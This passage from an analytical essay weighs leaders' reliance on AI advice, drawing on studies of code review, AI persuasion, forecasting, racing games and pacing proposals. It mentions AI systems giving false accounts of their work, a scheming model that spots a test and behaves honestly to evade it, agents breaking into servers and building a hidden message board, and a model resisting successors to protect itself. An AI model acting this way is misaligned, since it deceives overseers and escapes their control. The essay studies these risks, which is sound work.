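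Some of this evidence supports the claim that checking is a bottleneck. Reviewers' capacity for careful reading barely grew, and pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author. But this did not hold back output, because the company let more work bypass human reviewers.

Quality did not visibly suffer either. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues also describe the share of pull requests that developers merged as essentially flat, but it fell from 91% to 85%. The unmerged share therefore rose from 9% to 15%, which could be a sign of more wasted work.

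These results are evidence against the fear that less human checking quickly leads to visible failures. They are weaker evidence about failures that take longer to appear because, as He and colleagues acknowledge, the study's measures miss hidden defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. The company also chose its own level of risk in a setting where developers can undo most mistakes. An executive who approved a training run without reading the evidence could not undo that decision as easily.

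Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, recorded 180% more code changes and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases.

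The economists explain this with a model in which AI output and human effort are poor substitutes at each stage. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. Suppose that AI output *X* and human effort *H* count equally at some stage, an assumption made here for simplicity. Output at that stage is then

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

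If both start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling *X* raises output by 21%, and increasing *X* without limit raises it by only 26%, so more AI output soon makes very little difference unless people's effort also grows.

This fits the bottleneck claim better than the flat revert rates do, but Demirer and colleagues did not observe people struggling to review code. Developers may also have published few extra releases because much of the extra code wasn't worth releasing. The economists found more new apps in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but no increase in total use of newly launched apps. They can't tell whether the additional apps were poor or users hadn't discovered them. The two studies are compatible, because AI can help a company merge twice as many changes without doubling the number of finished products.

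### How persuasive AI can be

Someone who reads AI advice carefully may still be persuaded by a bad argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again.

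The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and AI systems beat them by a further 4.6 points. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and study what it would have said in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

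The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers limited its replies to about 55 words and made it wait about a minute and a half before answering. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly. The limits cut the number of factual claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all groups, persuaders who made more claims changed opinions more, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

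An executive could apply this result by asking for a short memo instead of a long conversation. That might remove the AI's advantage over a human advocate, but it would not make the AI harmless, since the slowed-down version still moved opinions by nearly ten points. Knowing more about an issue offers only modest protection, as the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew little and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

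In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. So the AI could affect what people did with small sums of their own money, as well as what they said.

When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Most of the effect would therefore fade before a voter with a year to reconsider had to decide, but a leader who must decide within ten days would act while it was close to its peak.

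These AI systems had instructions to persuade, whereas an honest adviser would not try to win the argument. The experiments therefore show how much influence an adviser that misdirects people could have, but not how often advisers do this. The participants were online volunteers who were not responsible for the policies and talked to only one side.

### Forecasts

Forecasting is a more favourable case for AI advice, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people to forecast the answers to six questions with the help of a language model. Some used a version that followed the practices of superforecasters, and others used one designed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events had happened before). Both groups were 24% to 28% more accurate than people who had a weaker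 model that gave no numerical predictions.

Surprisingly, the flawed assistant also helped. Answers in the puzzle experiments were either right or wrong, but a forecaster can improve a poor estimate by moving it partway towards a better one. Biased advice can therefore be useful if the person's first guess was further off than the advice. One question on which the forecasts varied wildly affected these results, and without it the good assistant clearly helped more than the flawed one.

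AI systems have since become strong forecasters themselves. In late 2025 superforecasters still led the best language models on ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2026 an AI system won a Metaculus Cup, a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus in which people also compete. Luck can greatly affect the result of one tournament, so this win doesn't establish that AI beats the best human teams in general. But a leader can no longer assume that good human forecasters will be more accurate than an AI system on the kinds of questions used in these tournaments.

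### Advice that takes the question as given

Accurate answers may help little if the adviser accepts a badly framed question. Forethought's April 2026 test, which included the case of the chief executive with a suspect model, put three other situations to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In one, a senior executive at OpenAI is about to enter a meeting where four teams will compete for computing power. AI already does most of the work staff used to do, so dividing up the computing power amounts to deciding how many workers each team has. The models analysed the teams' requests in detail and gave strong opinions, but they did not suggest that such a decision might need more than one meeting.

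They did somewhat better when a Senate aide asked which health bills to prioritise. A couple mentioned, but only in passing, that a pandemic bill with poor political prospects could do a lot of good. Forethought wanted them to raise this openly as a separate point, without pretending that the bill met the aide's criteria. An adviser that does this introduces an aim the user didn't ask about, but does so openly, so the user can discount it.

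This informal exercise took a couple of days. One person wrote the situations and the ideal answers and judged the models against them. Newer models may respond differently, and the exercise didn't test whether the advice led anyone to a worse decision. Still, it revealed a weakness that accuracy scores wouldn't show. An executive can partly correct for it by asking the model whether she should be making this decision alone, now, and with the information she has.

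### From coders and doctors to a chief executive

None of these experiments involved a leader making one grave decision. Some differences work in her favour. She has days to decide rather than 30 seconds, a great deal at stake, and colleagues who can argue with her. A board might catch errors that an individual would miss, although these studies tested only people working alone.

Other differences make over-reliance more likely. Participants in the third puzzle experiment rejected more bad advice when they had both a reward and immediate feedback. The executive has a reward but no immediate feedback, and the experiment doesn't show how well a reward works alone. People also seem to defer more when advice is hard to check, as strategic advice is.

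Researchers planted the wrong answers in the puzzle and mammogram experiments, while the assistant in the simulated consultations made its own mistakes. Neither kind of error was meant to exploit the person receiving the advice. The measured error rates are therefore a reasonable guide to the risk from honest mistakes, but they probably understate the risk from deliberately bad advice, because an adviser trying to mislead someone could save it for the most important decision.

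An average improvement is also less useful to the executive than to a health service. If AI raises diagnostic accuracy by 12 points, a health service with thousands of patients will almost certainly benefit overall, even though some patients will be worse off. The executive decides only once, so although a better chance of being right is still valuable to her, she won't have a long series of good outcomes to make up for a rare disaster.

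The findings about reviewers probably carry over best, because every organisation has a limited number of people who can read carefully. If her staff use AI to write three times as many briefs, they will probably check a smaller share of them, and she may see no sign of trouble for some time. The forecasting results apply to the parts of her decision that she can turn into questions with a clear answer by a certain date, such as whether a rival will release a stronger model within 90 days. She can't use them to judge how far to trust an AI's opinion on whether her own model is deceiving its testers, because she may never find out whether it was.

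## Competition with faster rivals, and ways to gain time

The chief executive with the suspect model has two competitors. If they follow AI advice while she deliberates unaided, they may release better models sooner, win over her customers and staff, and leave her with little say in how AI develops. Refusing advice might therefore be wrong for her company, even if it would be right for one without rivals. She could avoid this choice if she had more time, either because everyone slowed down or because she had settled the matter before it became urgent.

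### What a slow company loses

In his essay for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt writes that avoiding deference to AI systems becomes "increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible" as the systems improve. He estimates that even systems no smarter than the best human experts might run more than 30 times as fast as people. Forethought makes the milder claim that people who rely more on AI advice may gain influence. Neither claim comes with data. The experiments on people who use AI advice don't settle the matter, because none of them had an organisation that took advice compete with one that refused it.

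Greenblatt's idea of full deference also goes far beyond taking advice. AI systems would do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, manage threats from elsewhere and make the strategic decisions. He allows a middle course in which people keep the strategic decisions, but he expects human thinking to become uncompetitive quickly, so this stage might be short.

How much time a company loses by forgoing AI advice on strategy depends on how often other work has to wait for its decisions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company makes eight strategic decisions a year, and that each takes ten days unaided and three days with AI advice. If research has to wait for all eight, forgoing advice delays it by 8 × 7 = 56 days a year. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers a six-week delay substantial,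 given how close the leading American companies are. Losing eight weeks every year would be a serious handicap. But research doesn't usually stop while leaders deliberate. If only two of the eight decisions hold it up, the company loses two weeks a year, which it might well accept.

A company that is further ahead of its rivals has more time to deliberate. In Greenblatt's account, it can use its lead either to prepare before people defer to AI systems or to give those systems more time to work afterwards. He guesses that with a good start, the systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead. If he is right, a company three months ahead could deliberate for two of those months, while a company one week ahead would have no time to deliberate. He expects that nobody will know at the time how much lead the systems need.

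### A game between two companies

Suppose the executive and one rival both face the decision from the earlier break-even example, with the same invented figures. The average loss is 0.3 from a rushed unaided decision and 0.1 + 4.9*p* from following unchecked advice, where *p* is the chance of misdirection. Suppose also that if only one company follows AI advice, it gains 0.2 by getting ahead and the other loses 0.5 by falling behind. The loss is larger than the gain because a company that falls behind may lose the customers and researchers it needs to catch up. Finally, suppose that if advice misdirects either company, the other also loses 5, since an AI system that escapes its developer's control can harm anyone.

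The table shows the executive's expected loss. Her rival's losses mirror hers.

| What the two companies do | *p* = 5% | *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Both decide unaided | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| She follows advice, her rival decides unaided | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| She decides unaided, her rival follows advice | 1.05 | 1.30 |
| Both follow advice | 0.60 | 1.09 |

At a 5% chance of misdirection, she does better by following advice whatever her rival does. If he decides unaided, she loses 0.15 instead of 0.30, and if he follows advice, she loses 0.60 instead of 1.05. He reasons the same way, so both follow advice and each loses 0.60, twice what each would lose if both decided unaided. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had chosen otherwise.

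At 10%, her best choice depends on his. If he decides unaided, she should too, because she loses 0.30 instead of 0.39. If he follows advice, she still does better to follow it, losing 1.09 instead of 1.30. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and who will each chase a hare if they expect the others to leave. Neither company has a reason to break joint restraint once it exists, but each has to trust the other to keep it. If *q* is the chance that her rival decides unaided, she should do the same when

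0.30*q* + 1.30(1 − *q*) < 0.39*q* + 1.09(1 − *q*),

which means that *q* must exceed 0.7. She has to be more than 70% sure of him.

With these figures, the chance of misdirection determines which game the companies are in:

- Below 2%, both do best if both follow advice.
- Between 2% and 8%, they face a prisoner's dilemma.
- Between 8% and 14%, they face a stag hunt.
- Above 14%, each does better unaided, whatever the other does.

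Without a rival, the executive should accept a risk of at most about 4%. Competition doubles that limit if her rival holds back and more than triples it if he doesn't.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the first of these games to slowing AI development in general. Whether that game also describes AI advice depends on a risk that nobody can estimate to within a few percentage points. In the example, a difference of that size determines whether restraint collapses or can last.

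### What changes the game

The harm that misdirection can do probably grows as AI systems become more capable. If it does 20 units of harm to each company instead of 5, the upper limit falls from 14% to 3.5%, and at a 5% risk each company should refuse unchecked advice even if the other accepts it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) estimates that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face could be able to take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Rivals who believed this estimate would have less reason to race.

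The rewards for being ahead also matter. If a rule took away the gain of 0.2, then at a 5% risk the only company following AI advice would lose 0.35 instead of 0.15. That is worse than the 0.30 it loses under joint restraint, so the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt. If the rule also removed the loss from falling behind, each company would do best to refuse the advice whatever the other did. Common safety standards could work this way. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) argues for shared standards so that more cautious developers aren't at a competitive disadvantage.

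Amodei thinks caution can also benefit a company. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". He concedes that it works best for the leading company, and that a safety-minded company that stays in the lead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is then encouraging others to race to superintelligence as well.

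Rivals can also end up in the worse game because they disagree about the risk. If the executive thinks the chance of misdirection is 10% and her rival thinks it is 5%, he will follow advice whatever she does. Once she knows that, she should follow it too. In *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, Goldhaber fears that AI advisers could create such disagreements. Groups that listened to cautious models would hold back while others raced ahead, which he says would "turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma".

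If trustworthy advisers instead warned everyone against an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, as he hopes, a company that forgoes AI advice might miss a good argument for slowing down. But he also quotes David Mannheim's point that a company discards each model when its successor arrives, so a model that cared about its own survival would have a reason to oppose further development. An executive whose AI adviser recommended a pause would again have to check whether the advice was right or the model was merely protecting itself.

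She could call her rivals before assuming the worst about them, because Forethought warns that leaders are prone to believe without good evidence that their own safety culture is the best. But a call wouldn't let her verify a promise to forgo AI advice. Outsiders can't see whether a chief executive has consulted a chatbot, so it would be hard for her to become 70% sure that a rival was keeping the promise. Outsiders can more easily check whether a company has started a large training run, which occupies a data centre for weeks. Rivals who want time to think are therefore more likely to keep an agreement about the pace of development than one about advice.

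Some decisions hardly depend on rivals. If the executive's agents have broken into another company's servers, she should stop them, change the stolen passwords and tell the victim, however fast her competitors are moving. Gaining or losing ground to them then matters almost not at all, and her limit for unchecked advice returns to about 4%. Competition matters more when she decides how long to keep the system off. OpenAI reports that its September pause in training and testing came at a "real competitive cost".

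### Slowing everyone down

Joe Carlsmith, in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), uses the term "capability restraint" for the ability to hold back AI development when safety requires it. He lists it as one of three things a civilisation needs to handle advanced AI, along with progress in safety research and the ability to evaluate risks. Restraint gives safety work time to catch up with capability work, and it gives people more time to deliberate without AI advice. The oversight body that settles two questions a month but receives three would stop falling behind if development slowed by a third, assuming questions arrive in proportion to the speed of development.

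Amodei uses "pacing" to mean a mild form of restraint in which companies continue training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. He thought earlier calls for a pause, such as those of 2023, made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to reveal much about dangerous AI, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, so he now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He adds that the public needs time to deliberate about how society uses AI.

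On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They wanted these tools ready in case slowing down became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, and they acknowledged that competitive pressure kept any one company from doing so alone. Axios reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording, and thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

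Amodei's September essay went further and proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

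Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. This step helps with the stag hunt because an evaluator inside a rival's offices can provide some of the confidence that a telephone call can't. The second step needs government help because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Laws take time, so Amodei wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily in the meantime, The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

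Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed on the need for pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding releases would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during internal tests. A company can also use an unreleased model to build the next one.

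### Governments and the record by December

President Trump rejected a slowdown within days of the September essay. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." Garekar (2026) explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump sees AI mainly as a contest with China and wants as little regulation as possible. There is also a financial incentive not to slow down, since Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

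China was no more receptive. According to Alberto, Beijing dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and the *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb China's AI development. The critics had some grounds, since Amodei's plan keeps advanced chips from China while asking it to cooperate on safety. A country that expects to fall behind under an agreement has little reason to sign it. Amodei's November essay welcomes a smaller step, the White House's moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

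On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, September 2026). Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026).

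Congress passed no law on the most advanced AI. An article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office says many senior Democrats privately saw no advantage in offering a bill before the next Congress, when they expected to control the House. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* says a law is more likely now that the incoming Congress has a Democratic majority, but Trump could veto it.

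Amodei published an outline for such a law on 30 November. Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Regulators could block a release, or even internal training, if they judged the risk unacceptable. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that the outline also includes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successors. The table compares parts of the proposal with what Anthropic had done on its own by then.

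| Measure | Proposed for all leading companies | Anthropic by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Access like an employee's | Six METR researchers since mid-October |
| Wait before a new model helps build its successors | 60 to 90 days | 14 days |
| Holding back the next model | Until it meets mandatory safety thresholds | One delay of at least six weeks |

Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company has used the extra time to assign more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and to find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

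Anthropic's 14-day wait is short, though, at less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei proposes for everyone. If new models keep arriving about two months apart, as Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did, researchers could use each one for capability work during roughly three quarters of the time before the next. A 60-day wait would keep that research about one model behind and slow the feedback loop much more.

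OpenAI's November statement proposes that developers show their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. The requirements for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI also wants limits on how much smarter AI becomes than people, and these limits could change over time. It took one concrete step to support the proposal, publishing a measure of its own progress even though the information is commercially sensitive.

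Critics find this too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. thezvi supports much of Amodei's outline but doubts that audits will have any force, and he complains that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That reason would no longer apply if those states paused too, but his other reasons, AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely, still would.

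By December 2026 pacing had therefore gained the industry weeks rather than the year or two Amodei hoped for, and mostly at companies that chose to wait. A delay that long could help an executive whose safety team needs three weeks to read its records, but an oversight body with a growing backlog would soon need another delay.

### Deciding before the crisis

People can decide in advance how they will respond to a particular event, without needing anyone else's agreement. Then, when the event seems to have happened, they only have to confirm that it has. The rule needs a trigger (an observable event), a threshold (how much of it is enough) and a fixed response. It should also specify who judges whether the threshold has been met and what ends the response. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alarms is a small example.

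Suppose the executive's company had adopted such a rule six months ago, with the following invented details. Before each large training run, the company gives its newest model 2,000 short tasks in which cheating is possible, then asks the model what it did. Ordinary software flags answers that don't match the log, and two employees read every flagged case. If both employees agree that at least ten of the model's accounts are false, the company delays the next run by 30 days. The delay renews automatically until the safety team has explained the false accounts. Only the board can shorten the delay, and it must publish its reasons for doing so.

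The board chose ten by weighing false alarms against missed warnings. Earlier models that it considered honest gave false accounts in 0.2% of tasks, through confusion, so it expects four from a harmless model. If the false accounts occur independently, the number follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare events happen by chance. The board can then calculate how likely a model is to reach a given threshold:

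| Model's rate of false accounts | Expected number in 2,000 tasks | Chance of reaching 10 | Chance of reaching 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (harmless) | 4 | 0.8% | 11% |
| 0.4% | 8 | 28% | 69% |
| 1% | 20 | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

If the company runs the test monthly, a threshold of ten produces a false alarm about once every ten years. A threshold of seven catches far more of the mildly dishonest models but delays a harmless one more than once a year. Reasonable people could argue for either threshold, and settling the question might take weeks.

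They can have that argument before a crisis begins. In the earlier example, the executive had ten days, which was not enough time to analyse her question unaided or to check an AI system's recommendation. With the rule in place, she needs perhaps two days to run the test and have the flagged cases read. The board could take AI advice while drafting the rule, because it would have the 15 days needed to check that advice. Deciding in advance gives the company time to check some AI advice that it otherwise couldn't, and the company can still forgo AI advice once the crisis begins.

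A rule can also protect an executive from her own wishful thinking. Forethought worries that her attachment to her project and fear of losing to competitors would keep her from ever pausing, whatever the warning signs. It suggests that she publish the conditions under which she would pause alone, to keep herself honest. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that rivals can make certain deals, such as one to share power after advanced AI arrives, only before an intelligence explosion starts, because afterwards whoever is winning has much less reason to share.

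### Where advance decisions fail

People write rules for the dangers they can imagine. A test for false accounts would not have caught OpenAI's agents building themselves a message board in an internal software store. A catch-all rule, such as stopping whatever nobody can explain within a set time, covers more cases but causes more interruptions. The fixed response may still be wrong for the situation. If outsiders were attacking the company, a rule that shut down its strongest model could take away the tool its defenders were using to read the logs.

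The rule depends on measuring triggers, which is often harder than expected. A scheming model that recognised the 2,000 tasks as a test would answer all of them honestly and never reach the threshold. Capability thresholds have a similar problem. OpenAI proposes to base them largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which the company calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but the result depends on the text used, and a model that predicts text well isn't necessarily dangerous. OpenAI would also use other tests and admits that interpreting the standards will require some judgement, but the more judgement a trigger requires, the more people will have to deliberate during the crisis.

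Companies can also withdraw their promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out safeguards that the company must add as its models reach stated levels of capability and risk. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026).

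The new condition fits the two-player game, in which holding back alone puts a player at a disadvantage. But it also removes most of the pledge's value as an advance decision, because Anthropic may rarely have a significant lead over such close rivals, and its leaders would have to decide during the crisis whether they had one. In the same year, Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks, which shows that a company can wait without having promised to. But outsiders can't plan around a delay that depends on what the company's leaders think at the time.

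In his November essay, Amodei makes another such promise, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out. thezvi also notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's SB 53 separate from its own policy. With two documents, a company can put its demanding promises in the one that the law doesn't enforce.

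Companies are more likely to keep a promise when breaking it would leave them worse off. In the game with a 5% risk of misdirection, a company that abandons joint restraint is better off by 0.16 if its rival keeps to it, and by 0.46 if its rival has abandoned it too. A penalty slightly above 0.16 would therefore keep both companies in the agreement as long as they trusted each other, and one above 0.46 would keep them in it even without trust. Bad publicity may not be a large enough penalty. A regulator who could block a training run might impose one that is, but Congress had given no regulator that power by December 2026. For now, the executive would have to let someone else constrain her, such as a board that can veto the run or an evaluator free to publish the test results.

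## What decision-makers lose and keep by staying slower

Suppose the chief executive's board makes her postpone the training run by three weeks. She now has time to decide without AI advice, but that alone is no reason to refuse it. Besides any ground she loses to faster rivals, she would give up warnings, explanations and ideas that AI systems could offer. In return, she would keep her own judgement and stay in practice at using it. Hardly anyone has measured these losses and gains, so the case on either side rests mostly on argument.

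### Six days in October 1962

Deliberating slowly seems to have helped in the Cuban missile crisis. The president's advisers had six days before he announced a naval blockade, and Robert Kennedy thought it essential that they could argue, disagree and argue again. In his memoir, *Thirteen Days* (Kennedy, 1969), he wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a course with "far greater risks" (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* misquotes this as "far more risks").

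Robert Kennedy's memoir flatters him, but the recordings of the meetings support his remark, partly with evidence that reflects badly on him. *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (White, 2007) shows that on 16 October, the first day, he favoured invading Cuba and wondered aloud about finding a pretext. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, proposed the blockade that day, and George Ball of the State Department compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. Robert Kennedy adopted Ball's comparison two days later and was championing the blockade by the 19th. The president had also begun by favouring an air strike. Graham Allison writes in the Christian Science Monitor's *Fifty years after Cuban missile crisis* (2012) that Robert Kennedy had no doubt his brother would have ordered one, followed by an invasion, if he had had to choose within 48 hours. The president didn't know that the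 Soviet commander in Cuba had about 100 tactical nuclear weapons.

The extra days therefore probably led to a safer choice, but they didn't make President Kennedy steadily more cautious. On 20 October he wanted an air strike soon after the blockade if the Soviets kept building, and on the 25th he suggested that bombing the missile base might be better than tightening the blockade. Robert Kennedy later said that if any of six advisers had been president, the world might have been blown up. In his memoir he wrote that "more than time is necessary", because a president also needs people who disagree with one another.

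His remark compares a slow unaided decision with a hurried unaided one. The executive could also make a quick decision with good advice or a slow one with well-checked advice, and the events of 1962 are little evidence about those options. A fast adviser might have proposed the blockade within an hour, or it might have argued for war. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and no model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure. At most, they reduced the level of violence. These models were playing leaders rather than advising them, and stronger ones have since appeared, so the result is weak evidence about advice in a real crisis, but it doesn't support the hope that faster advice would be calmer.

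Kennedy also thought, to his surprise, that leaders have time to deliberate in most great crises, but he knew only crises with human adversaries.

### Warnings, options and work that AI systems did

An executive who forgoes AI advice may miss an option or a warning that nobody on her staff would have found. One good option can matter a great deal, as McNamara's did. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that well-curated AI advice could greatly improve on unaided judgement, even on political and ethical questions, for instance by predicting a policy's effects. They are describing a possibility, not reporting a finding. The results for AI reviewers and AI forecasters give it some support, but Forethought's test of chatbots does not.

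The case for using AI advice is stronger for warnings than for lists of options. If an AI system warns a decision-maker that two test results contradict each other, she can check both and lose only a few minutes if the warning is wrong. A list of options is harder to judge because she can't see what the system left out.

She may also lose the ability to follow work that AI systems produced, and the case for a loss is strongest here. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could not have read all the transcripts themselves, and safety assessments are also becoming too much for people to review unaided. In *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* (2026), thezvi complains that most of Anthropic's assessment of that model consists of Claude evaluating Claude, with little or no human supervision, and that outside testers got only days. If the executive sets such an assessment aside because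 it is AI advice, she has very little evidence left. For now she can question the employees who supervised the work, but as AI systems do more of it, fewer employees will understand it well enough to answer.

### Unwelcome ideas and missed agreements

MacAskill and Moorhouse also fear that people will ignore important new ideas. The theory of evolution and the discovery that the earth goes round the sun upset the social order of their day, and AI systems might make equally unsettling discoveries. People might dismiss them out of inertia or self-interest, or because they have learned that AI can argue well for anything and have stopped listening. A rule against AI advice would require decision-makers to stop listening too.

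This could be the largest loss, but nobody can estimate it because nobody knows what the ideas are. It may also be smaller than it looks. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, predicts that people would ignore AI systems' most radical moral advice even after asking for it, just as few people who conclude that they should give most of their money to charity do so. If the executive would have ignored the advice anyway, she loses nothing by not asking. That prediction is probably too pessimistic. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which brief conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20% for a couple of months. But AI can also persuade people of false claims, so someone who refuses to listen avoids bad ideas as well as good ones.

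Decision-makers who forgo AI advice may also lose agreements that AI could have helped to negotiate. Two companies might both be willing to pause for 30 days, but neither will say so first because that would reveal how far along it is. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that each side could fully brief an AI delegate. The delegates would negotiate, report only the agreed terms and forget everything else. Goldhaber considers governments, which may be tempted to sabotage a rival's AI project before it brings a decisive advantage. He hopes that trusted AI advisers would help all of them see which moves risk disaster and which agreements would hold.

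*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (a post from August 2026) adds that AI systems might be more trusted negotiating partners than people because the other side could inspect their "source-code". One reader objected that developers train today's models rather than write them, and that a model can't interpret its own weights any better than a person can interpret their own neurons. This objection seems right. If it is, AI systems would still be skilled negotiators, but the other side would have no special reason to trust them.

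People struck a similar bargain without AI in 1962, when Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles in Turkey would soon be gone, while insisting that this was not part of any deal. AI might make such bargains more common, but this is speculative. Part of this loss also comes from refusing to let an AI settle the terms itself, which goes beyond refusing its advice.

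### Errors that differ from the machine's

In early 2026 Anthropic was short of time and used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating that same model. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* (2026) points out that Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card and acknowledged that the practice could let a misaligned model influence the tools meant to measure it. People who judge a model unaided will make mistakes, but the model won't have caused them. This is the best argument for forgoing AI advice when the question is about the AI itself.

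Consulting another company's model is a limited check because both models may make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after accounting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance.

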